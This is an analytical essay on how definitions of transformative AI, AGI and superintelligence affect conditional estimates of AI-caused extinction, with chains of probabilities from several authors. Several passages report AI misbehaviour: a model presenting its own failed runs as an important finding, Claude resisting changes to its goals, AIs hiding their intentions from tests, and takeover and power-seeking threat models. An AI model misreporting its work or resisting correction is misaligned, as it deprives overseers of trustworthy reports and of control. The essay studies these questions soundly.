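*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he co-founded, so he cared mainly about how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He argued against dismissing such a change as unprecedented, because two have happened in roughly the last 10,000 years.

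This leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of the following ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
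- It is itself the technology that drives the change, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

AI could meet either definition while being bad at most of what people do. A system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would be transformative if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky made the term looser than AGI or superintelligence to include such cases.

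Other people used the term "transformative AI" even more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticises it as ambiguous, because some people meant a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine and others meant something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a short note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind. Electricity never threatened humanity with extinction, so someone who expects transformative AI to have a similar effect has little reason to give a high p(doom|TAI).

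Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They quote Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution next to this definition, as if the two were equivalent, but their own is much harder to meet. It requires only that machines have this capability, even if nobody has put them to work, and full automation follows only "if implemented".

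Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Growiec and Prettner consider transformative AI a somewhat higher bar, because it must also be useful throughout the economy. Nobody has agreed how wide the range of tasks must be for AGI, but the two prize contests of 2022 and 2023 made the term more precise by adding a price. Beckstead described a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, about $50,000 for a full-time year. Open Philanthropy (2023) used AGI to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all "economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. "Strategically" presumably covers work such as military planning, which matters more to a takeover than most paid jobs do.

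Superintelligence is the most demanding cognitive condition, but it doesn't include physical work. A superintelligence would fail Growiec and Prettner's test if it existed before there were enough capable robots to lay bricks and look after patients. They expect the gap to be short because they think transformative AI will be able to control machines in the physical world and may improve itself until it is decidedly superhuman.

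### Why a stricter condition changes the answer

The stricter the condition, the fewer the futures that satisfy it, so the probability of arrival falls. The risk given arrival often rises, because the futures that drop out are the ones with weaker and presumably less dangerous AI. Suppose that every superintelligence would also count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Then:

P(doom | transformative) = P(super | transformative) × P(doom | super) + P(not super | transformative) × P(doom | transformative but not super)

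Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI becomes transformative in this loose sense and thinks half of those futures also contain superintelligence. She puts the risk of extinction at 20% with superintelligence and 4% without it. Her probability of extinction is therefore 12% given transformative AI and 20% given superintelligence. She would sound much more worried if an interviewer asked about superintelligence, even though her beliefs would be the same. Her overall probability of extinction from AI is 9.6%, of which 8 percentage points come from futures with superintelligence and 1.6 from futures with only weaker transformative AI.

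A stricter definition of transformative AI can lower p(doom|TAI). For example, an AI that is brilliant at virology and hacking but can't do carpentry might kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner's definition requires an AI that can do every job, so transformative AI would never have arrived in that future and the deaths wouldn't count towards p(doom|TAI). If many of the worst futures are like this, their definition leaves some of the danger out of the estimate.

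Beckstead avoided this problem by counting AGI as having automatically arrived if AI causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential. But the condition then includes part of the outcome. Suppose the chance of AGI by the $25 test is 50% and the risk given AGI is 15%, so the chance of a catastrophe from AGI is 7.5%. If there is another 1% chance that a weaker AI causes a catastrophe first, the rule adds that 1% to both the numerator and the denominator, and the risk given AGI becomes 8.5 divided by 51, or about 17%. The increase is small here, but it would be large for someone who expected weaker AI to be the main danger.

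### Whether the conditions are met in December 2026

| Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A change as large as the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | Hasn't happened, though it may have begun |
| AI does all the work of scientists, unaided, on a technology that drives such a change (Karnofsky) | Unmet on the public evidence |
| AI can do most of the jobs of 2016 at human cost (Karnofsky) | Unmet |
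| AGI, with no threshold stated | Disputed |
| AGI at human cost (Beckstead; Open Philanthropy) | Unmet |
| Every economically valuable task (Growiec and Prettner) | Unmet |
| Superintelligence | Unmet |

The dispute about AGI intensified in the autumn. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was more guarded about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning superb at some things and oddly poor at others. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how wide "a wide range" is, which more testing can't settle.

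For anyone who agrees with Brockman, the chance that AGI arrives is 100%, so P(doom|AGI) equals P(doom). Such a person also can't reuse a 2023 estimate conditional on AGI unless the AGI that the forecaster had in mind resembles the systems that now exist.

The evidence on the stricter conditions comes from giving AI real tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

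*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could actually be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and an error of that size would change the date by only about four months.

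That date should not be read as the arrival of transformative AI, because most employers need work that succeeds more than half the time and the trend comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review account in which METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

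Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same weakness when it gave models its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

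Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 still scored 82%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points between them. The lack of passes also understates what AI can do, because Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that Epoch now partly automates. Removing tasks that AI can do leaves those it is more likely to fail.

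The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a broader sample of work. It reports results on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as automated only if human judges think a client would accept the AI's work. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current model, automated 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the centre first released the test. Newer models may well do better, but 15.8% is far from nearly all tasks. The test also covers only work that people can do on a computer, which leaves out much of the world's work, such as farming, building, cleaning and caring for people.

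Economic statistics don't show anything like the industrial revolution either. Growiec and Prettner think that output could eventually grow at the pace of computing hardware, 20–30% a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly. However, people in 1780 didn't know that they were in an industrial revolution, and historians may date the start of an AI revolution to a year that has already passed.

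### How close superintelligence might be

The strongest evidence that things could change quickly comes from inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace.

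Cotra argues that for overall AI progress to double, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers are now working about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. If faster progress speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

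Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the redacted material. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Still, a doubling of progress is a large effect and makes a short gap between transformative AI and superintelligence more plausible. If the gap is short, nearly every future with one also contains the other, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster conditions on.

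### The deadline and the horizon

A complete estimate needs a deadline for the AI's arrival and a horizon, the period after arrival in which extinction would count. The Future Fund set only a deadline, Christiano set only a horizon, and Hubinger's "next decade" has to serve as both.

The definition of arrival also determines when the horizon begins. It begins when machines become able to do everything under Growiec and Prettner's definition, even if companies take years to adopt them, and when the great change begins under Karnofsky's looser one. If these moments are eight years apart, two forecasters using different definitions who both say "within ten years of transformative AI" mean periods that overlap by only two years.

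Growiec and Prettner's survival formula shows how much the horizon matters:

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

M(t) is now the chance of surviving t years after arrival at a yearly hazard m. The integral adds up the hazard over the period. The exponential accounts for the fact that humanity can go extinct only once, so each year's hazard applies only to the futures in which it has survived until then. With a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, the integral over 50 years is 0.25, and M(50) is about 78%. The probability of extinction is 22% over 50 years and 39% over 100.

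There is no reason to expect the hazard to stay constant. The table compares three patterns that all give 22% over 50 years.

| Yearly hazard after arrival | Extinct within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, constant | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 3.5% at first, halving every five years | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| Zero at first, rising by 0.02 percentage points a year | 1% | 22% | 63% |

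The falling hazard fits the view that the danger lies in the transition. Growiec and Prettner argue, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that there is no room for trial and error with AI that takes control, so we have to align it on the first critical try. If so, a humanity that survives the first few decades has probably escaped the danger permanently. The rising hazard fits the failure in which side effects of growth build up unnoticed. Someone who expected that failure could be mistaken for an optimist if asked only about the first ten years, because they would answer 1%.

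A fixed end date causes a different problem. Suppose the question is whether humanity will die out by 2100, and the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year once transformative AI exists. If it arrives in 2030, the risk runs for 70 years and the probability of extinction is 30%. If it arrives in 2070, the risk runs for 30 years and the probability is 14%. The earlier arrival looks twice as dangerous, although the annual risk is the same in both cases.

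### Early and late arrival

Early arrival may also really be more dangerous, because it leaves less time for research on alignment. p(doom|TAI) is then an average of the risks at different arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is, given that TAI arrives at all:

P(doom | TAI) = Σ P(arrives at date d | TAI) × P(doom | arrives at date d)

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that TAI arrives early, with a 30% risk of extinction if it does, a 40% chance that it arrives late, with a 10% risk, and a 10% chance that it never arrives. Early and late arrival contribute 15 and 4 percentage points, so the overall probability of extinction from TAI is 19%. Dividing by the 90% chance of arrival gives a p(doom|TAI) of about 21%.

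That figure can change even if nobody learns anything about how dangerous AI is. If the same person reads Cotra's essay and then gives early arrival a 70% chance and late arrival 25%, p(doom|TAI) rises to 25%. If the early period instead passes without TAI, TAI can only arrive late, and p(doom|TAI) falls to 10%. If a contest set its deadline before the late period, it would count only early arrivals, and this person's answer would be 30%.

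People disagree enough about dates for this to matter. The expected arrival dates that Growiec and Prettner collected include 2027, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 2047, from a survey of AI researchers. In 2023 the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest gave probabilities of about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043. Some of the tenfold spread in their estimates of the risk given AGI by 2070 could therefore come from disagreement about whether AGI would arrive early or late in that period.

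### Learning that TAI has arrived and bringing it about

A conditional probability describes what we should believe on learning that something is true, which can differ from what would happen if we made it true. For example, people who see others carrying umbrellas should expect rain, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. Researchers who study causation write P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone brings B about, using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(doom | do(TAI)) is the probability of extinction if someone chose to build transformative AI.

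It can differ from P(doom | TAI) because arrival is evidence about the kind of world we live in. If transformative AI arrives, probably no international pause held, and companies probably raced each other to build it. Growiec and Prettner expect competitive pressure to push firms into handing decisions to AI. That pressure makes arrival more likely, and it may also make the AI less safe.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world:

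| World | Probability | Chance that TAI arrives | Risk of extinction if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Governments hold them back | 50% | 30% | 10% |

TAI arrives in 60% of all futures, and companies are racing in three quarters of these. The risk of doom given TAI is 30% with racing and 10% without, so P(doom | TAI) is three quarters of 30% plus one quarter of 10%, which is 25%. If TAI instead arrived in every future and nothing else changed, worlds with and without racing would count equally, and P(doom | do(TAI)) would be 20%.

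But "nothing else changes" is a big assumption. The risk in the cautious world might be 10% only because developers there wait until they know how to make the AI safe. Someone who built it without waiting would lose that protection. If the risk then rose to 30%, as in the racing world, P(doom | do(TAI)) would be 30%, which is higher than P(doom | TAI). So P(doom | do(TAI)) can be higher or lower than P(doom | TAI), depending on who builds the AI, when, and what precautions they skip. The difference disappears if TAI is certain to arrive in both kinds of world, because we then learn nothing from its arrival about which one we are in.

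A person deciding whether to save for retirement in 2060 needs P(doom | TAI), because she will watch events rather than direct them. A company deciding whether to build the AI needs P(doom | do(TAI)) for its own way of building it. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, needs the same probability as the company and also has to compare it with the risk of not building the AI.

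Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a causal claim in its title. "It" means superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's, and "anyone" includes careful builders as well as reckless ones. In the example above, the risk would then be close to 100% in both kinds of world, so it would be the same whether we learned that someone had built such a superintelligence or chose to build it ourselves. Their view is easy to misapply to other conditions. Someone could agree with them and still give a low p(doom|TAI) if she expected humanity to stop at AI that can do every job without being vastly more intelligent than us, or to wait for much better methods. The title leaves no room for careful builders to do better than reckless ones, so readers who doubt the claim could examine that assumption.

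### Estimates that change the risk

Publishing an estimate can also change the risk being estimated. One objection to the Future Fund's prize was that a high estimate of the risk from AGI would lead people to do more to reduce it, while a low estimate would make them relax and so raise it. On this view, the fund and its prize were already reducing the probability that contestants had to estimate. Beckstead wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was at least trying to base its spending on such estimates.

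Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody responded to any estimate, and that each percentage point in the published estimate, q, prompts enough work on safety to remove half a point of risk:

risk = 30% − q/2

If the fund publishes 30%, the risk falls to 15%, and if it publishes 10%, the risk is 25%. Only an estimate of 20% is correct after people react to it. An estimate of 30% would be too pessimistic, but publishing it would make everyone safer.

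One half is surely far too large for a single fund's estimate. A warning that gets 150 million views, as Coxon's did, might have more effect. A high estimate could also backfire, because governments that treat it as proof of how powerful the technology is may hurry to build it before their rivals do.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by stating what response they assume. One participant in the discussion of the prize wanted estimates of the risk "as things stand", with no significant further progress on alignment or regulation, and thought it much easier to argue for a risk above 35% on that basis. Another replied that this means asking what would happen if someone invented AGI tomorrow, which isn't a useful prediction. That objection is fair if AGI is decades away, because safety research will progress in that time. It is weaker in December 2026 for anyone who takes Cotra's extrapolation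 seriously, since there may not be time for much to change before the AI arrives.

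## Splitting the conditional probability into steps

Hardly anyone has a direct sense of how likely extinction is once transformative AI exists. People may find it easier to judge how likely AI is to take charge of the world, and how likely an AI in charge is to have bad goals. Several authors have therefore split the probability into steps and multiplied their estimates for each step. Their results range from far below 1% to more than 75%, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they arrange the steps differently.

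### Growiec and Prettner's tree

Growiec and Prettner use four steps, and each probability assumes a particular outcome of the steps before it:

| Symbol | Probability that | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | TAI arrives within the chosen period | Nothing |
| p2 | AI takes over | TAI has arrived |
| p3 | The AI in charge is misaligned | AI has taken over |
| p4 | The AI in charge is not corrigible | AI has taken over and its goals are good at first |

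A corrigible AI has goals that are still open to correction after it is built, and that stay sound as it changes.

Two routes lead to doom. Either TAI arrives, takes over and is misaligned, which has probability p1p2p3, or it starts out aligned but fails to correct its goals when something goes wrong, which has probability p1p2(1 − p3)p4. No future follows both routes, so the probabilities add up:

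p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

Both terms contain p1, because this kind of doom requires TAI. Dividing by p1 gives

p(doom|TAI) = p2[p3 + (1 − p3)p4]

The expression in brackets is the chance that a takeover ends badly. It also equals 1 − (1 − p3)(1 − p4), since a takeover ends well only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible.

Growiec and Prettner think competitive pressure on companies could make p2 high even if no AI wants power. Their case for a substantial p3 includes Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. An AI told to maximise GDP or reported life satisfaction might do so in ways that make life worse. As for p4, an AI has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it would then stop pursuing its current ones. They note that Greenblatt and colleagues observed such resistance in Anthropic's Claude in 2024.

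Growiec and Prettner illustrate the formula with inputs they chose to roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people. They warn that these inputs are not the views of the people named. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts to estimate p1 to p4. The table shows five of their nine scenarios, and its last column applies the conditional formula to each scenario's inputs.

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | Given TAI |
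|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 100% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.9% |

In "Radically Agnostic", matched to Yoshua Bengio's 20%, the risk given TAI is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 37.5%. TAI has a 50% chance of arriving, so the overall risk is 18.75%. In "Machines of Loving Grace", matched to Dario Amodei's 10–25%, the risk given TAI is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. TAI is certain to arrive, so the overall risk is the same. The two overall risks are almost equal today, but if TAI arrived tomorrow, the first would double to 37.5% while the second stayed at 19.5%.

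The steps also show which improvements would reduce the risk most. In "Machines of Loving Grace", guaranteeing that AI starts with good goals (p3 = 0) would lower the risk given TAI from 19.5% to 15%. Guaranteeing corrigibility (p4 = 0) would lower it to 9%, because most takeovers in that scenario begin with an aligned AI and half of those go wrong later.

### Doom without a takeover

In their tree, Growiec and Prettner give futures without a takeover no existential risk from AI, although they accept elsewhere that accidents and misuse add to the danger. Suppose q is the chance that TAI leads to extinction in a future without a takeover. Then

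p(doom|TAI) = p2[p3 + (1 − p3)p4] + (1 − p2)q

If q is 5%, the risk given TAI rises from 19.5% to 23% in "Machines of Loving Grace" and from 1.9% to 6.4% in "Nothing Ever Changes". In the most optimistic scenario, which Growiec and Prettner match to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, p2, p3 and p4 are all 1%, and the risk given TAI rises from 0.02% to about 5%. The 5% is arbitrary, but even a q of 0.5% would make the risk in this scenario about 25 times higher. The less likely someone thinks a takeover is, the more of their p(doom|TAI) comes from the branch that Growiec and Prettner set to zero.

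Counting every misaligned takeover as doom, by contrast, overstates the risk of extinction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind, which is older and longer, is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It considers what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the preceding ones are true.

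| By 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
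| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought the world might well stop the problem after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far less than the loss of everything. He was also unsure whether developers would deploy unsafe systems. Tests would probably reveal many problems, but an AI might hide its intentions, and less careful companies might put pressure on the others. He considered his numbers rough, since low and high inputs gave estimates from 1% to 40%.

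Dividing the total by 65% gives a risk of about 7.9% if APS systems become feasible. This is the closest figure in his report to p(doom|TAI), but people might not have enough incentive to build these systems even if they could. Assuming they do have strong incentives raises the risk to 9.9%. Both estimates include outcomes other than extinction, and they count only catastrophes that happen by 2070.

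In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His estimate of the risk given APS systems must then be above 10% too, since a catastrophe from APS systems can happen only if they are feasible. Faster progress alone can hardly explain the change, because the total would have risen only to 7.9% if APS systems had become certain and his probabilities for the other premises had stayed the same. He must have become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out, which he had originally thought might add a percentage point or two.

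### Whether AIs would seek that much power

Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals might all seek power because money, computing power and freedom from interference would help them achieve almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea fail to support the premises. Showing that power would be useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would pursue it until humanity was permanently disempowered. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

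Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, for example by valuing green tea slightly too much. But to cause doom, an AI would have to care far too little about what happens to us, or value something else enough to outweigh it. The known cases of goals going wrong are much milder. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began hoarding keys. Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

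A refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would do with real power. An AI could also understand human values without sharing them, as con artists do. Still, Thorstad is right that the step from slightly wrong goals to catastrophic ones needs an argument, which examples with tomatoes don't provide.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards to the states it can reach. Being shut down closes off nearly every option. For instance, suppose a patient agent can either be shut down, which is a single state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If we assign three different rewards to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a third of the time, so the agent usually avoids it.

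Thorstad replies with the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states, it contains the highest reward eight times out of ten, and by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the eight states are much the same, in which case we can learn little about what real agents will do by counting states.

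Thorstad's criticism does limited damage to Carlsmith's argument because the two concern different claims. Thorstad disputes that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, whereas Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to do harm, and Carlsmith counts the total power that all of them gain. If companies deployed 1,000 different systems and each independently had a 0.1% chance of seeking power destructively, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. But real systems are often copies of one another, so they aren't independent, and one rogue system might be easy to stop.

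Someone persuaded by Thorstad might lower the alignment premise from 40% to 10% and the power-seeking premise from 65% to 20%, which would reduce the risk given that APS systems are feasible from 7.9% to 0.6%. Thorstad's own total, in his review of Carlsmith's report, was 0.00002%, or one in five million. A number that low needs positive reasons to expect safety, because weak arguments for a premise don't show that the premise is almost certainly false.

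### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They list four ways humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but we reliably detect and disable them.

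Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the scientific barriers fail, times the chance that a ban fails if they do, and so on for the other two. The paper compares this to tossing as many as four biased coins in turn, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads.

The table gives the result for several imaginary people. Its last column leaves out the scientific barriers and the ban, so it gives the risk once extremely powerful AI exists.

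| | Chance that each way succeeds, in order | Doom overall | Doom given powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each way a 5% to 25% chance. They put this person's range at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

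Cappelen and colleagues conclude that doom is at least 5% likely. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom and look ahead a few thousand years, so their probability of extinction within a century would be lower. The long period also makes survival harder. A ban would have to last the whole time, even though every country could gain by breaking it, and oversight would have to keep getting more reliable as AI became more capable.

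They argue for 5% by supposing that there is at most an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will save us, which leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of doom no higher than 5%, optimists must then be at least 75% confident that we would survive its arrival. The authors think this is a strong view. But someone who gave good goals a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if goals fail, would already be 75% confident. Adding a third safeguard with a 50% chance of working if the first two fail would make them 87.5% confident. The 5% therefore depends on the list of safeguards being nearly complete. The authors acknowledge that there might be other ways to survive and leave it to readers to add them.

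### Long chains and low numbers

Carlsmith's chain and the list of survival stories both multiply the probabilities of several things that must all happen for humanity to be doomed. Adding another required step can lower the product but not raise it. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely this way.

Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky criticizes Silver for failing to imagine how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far, though he doesn't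 claim that 2% was a foolish estimate in August.

Chains also go wrong when people forget that a step may be unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later encyclopedia-style version of the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention. Another problem is that people dislike assigning extreme probabilities. Someone who never went above 80% for any step would give a ten-step event at most about an 11% chance, and a twenty-step event at most about 1%, however likely it really was.

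Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had already assumed at each step that the earlier ones went right, and that the method is probably good in general. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post partly agreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that if many unlikely things had gone right for cryonics, it would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would make the later steps more likely too. The commenter added that this is hard to account for across 30 separate guesses. Another commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who said the top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time.

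Multiplying conditional probabilities gives exactly the right answer if the inputs are right, but small errors in the inputs compound quickly. If Carlsmith's estimates were ten percentage points too low for each of the four middle premises and four points too low for the last, the risk given that APS systems are feasible would be 17% instead of 7.9%.

Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a shorter chain. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and 20% that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. He treated his total as a lower bound because a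 catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives.

### Lists of ways to fail

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks survival, not doom, requires a long chain of things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. By "disjunctive" he means that any one of many failures would be enough to cause ruin. For humanity to survive, he argues, a leading AI developer must have a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem, mostly without an AGI to study. The developer's managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

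A list like this can make doom look likely even if every item on it will probably go well. If survival required 15 things and each independently had a 90% chance of going right, humanity would have only a 21% chance of surviving. Adding up many separate routes to disaster can exaggerate the risk in the same way. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 2% chance. Overestimating each at 5% raises the total from 20% to 50%.

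Soares expected this objection. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He also accepts that no list, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of Covid-19. He adds that not every item is strictly necessary, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries.

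One commenter objected that Soares's list omits the crucial assumption that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat us. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that power-seeking that did a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing itself. But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so this is weaker evidence about a conflict in which humans control the electricity supply.

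Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how difficult alignment is and how well people would respond if it failed. The number of steps doesn't explain most of the gap between their estimates, because Soares also used three premises when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and they cover nearly the same questions. He gave an 85% chance that APS systems would be feasible, 95% that alignment would be the harder path, and 95% that catastrophe would follow. That comes to 77% overall and 90% given feasibility, compared with about 5% and 7% in Carlsmith's short version.

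### When the steps are correlated

Suppose humanity needs four things to go right to survive, and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, it survives in 6.25% of futures. But suppose half of all futures have competent governments and companies, so each thing goes right 90% of the time, while in the other half each goes right only 10% of the time. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but humanity survives in 66% of the first half and almost none of the second, which is 33% of all futures.

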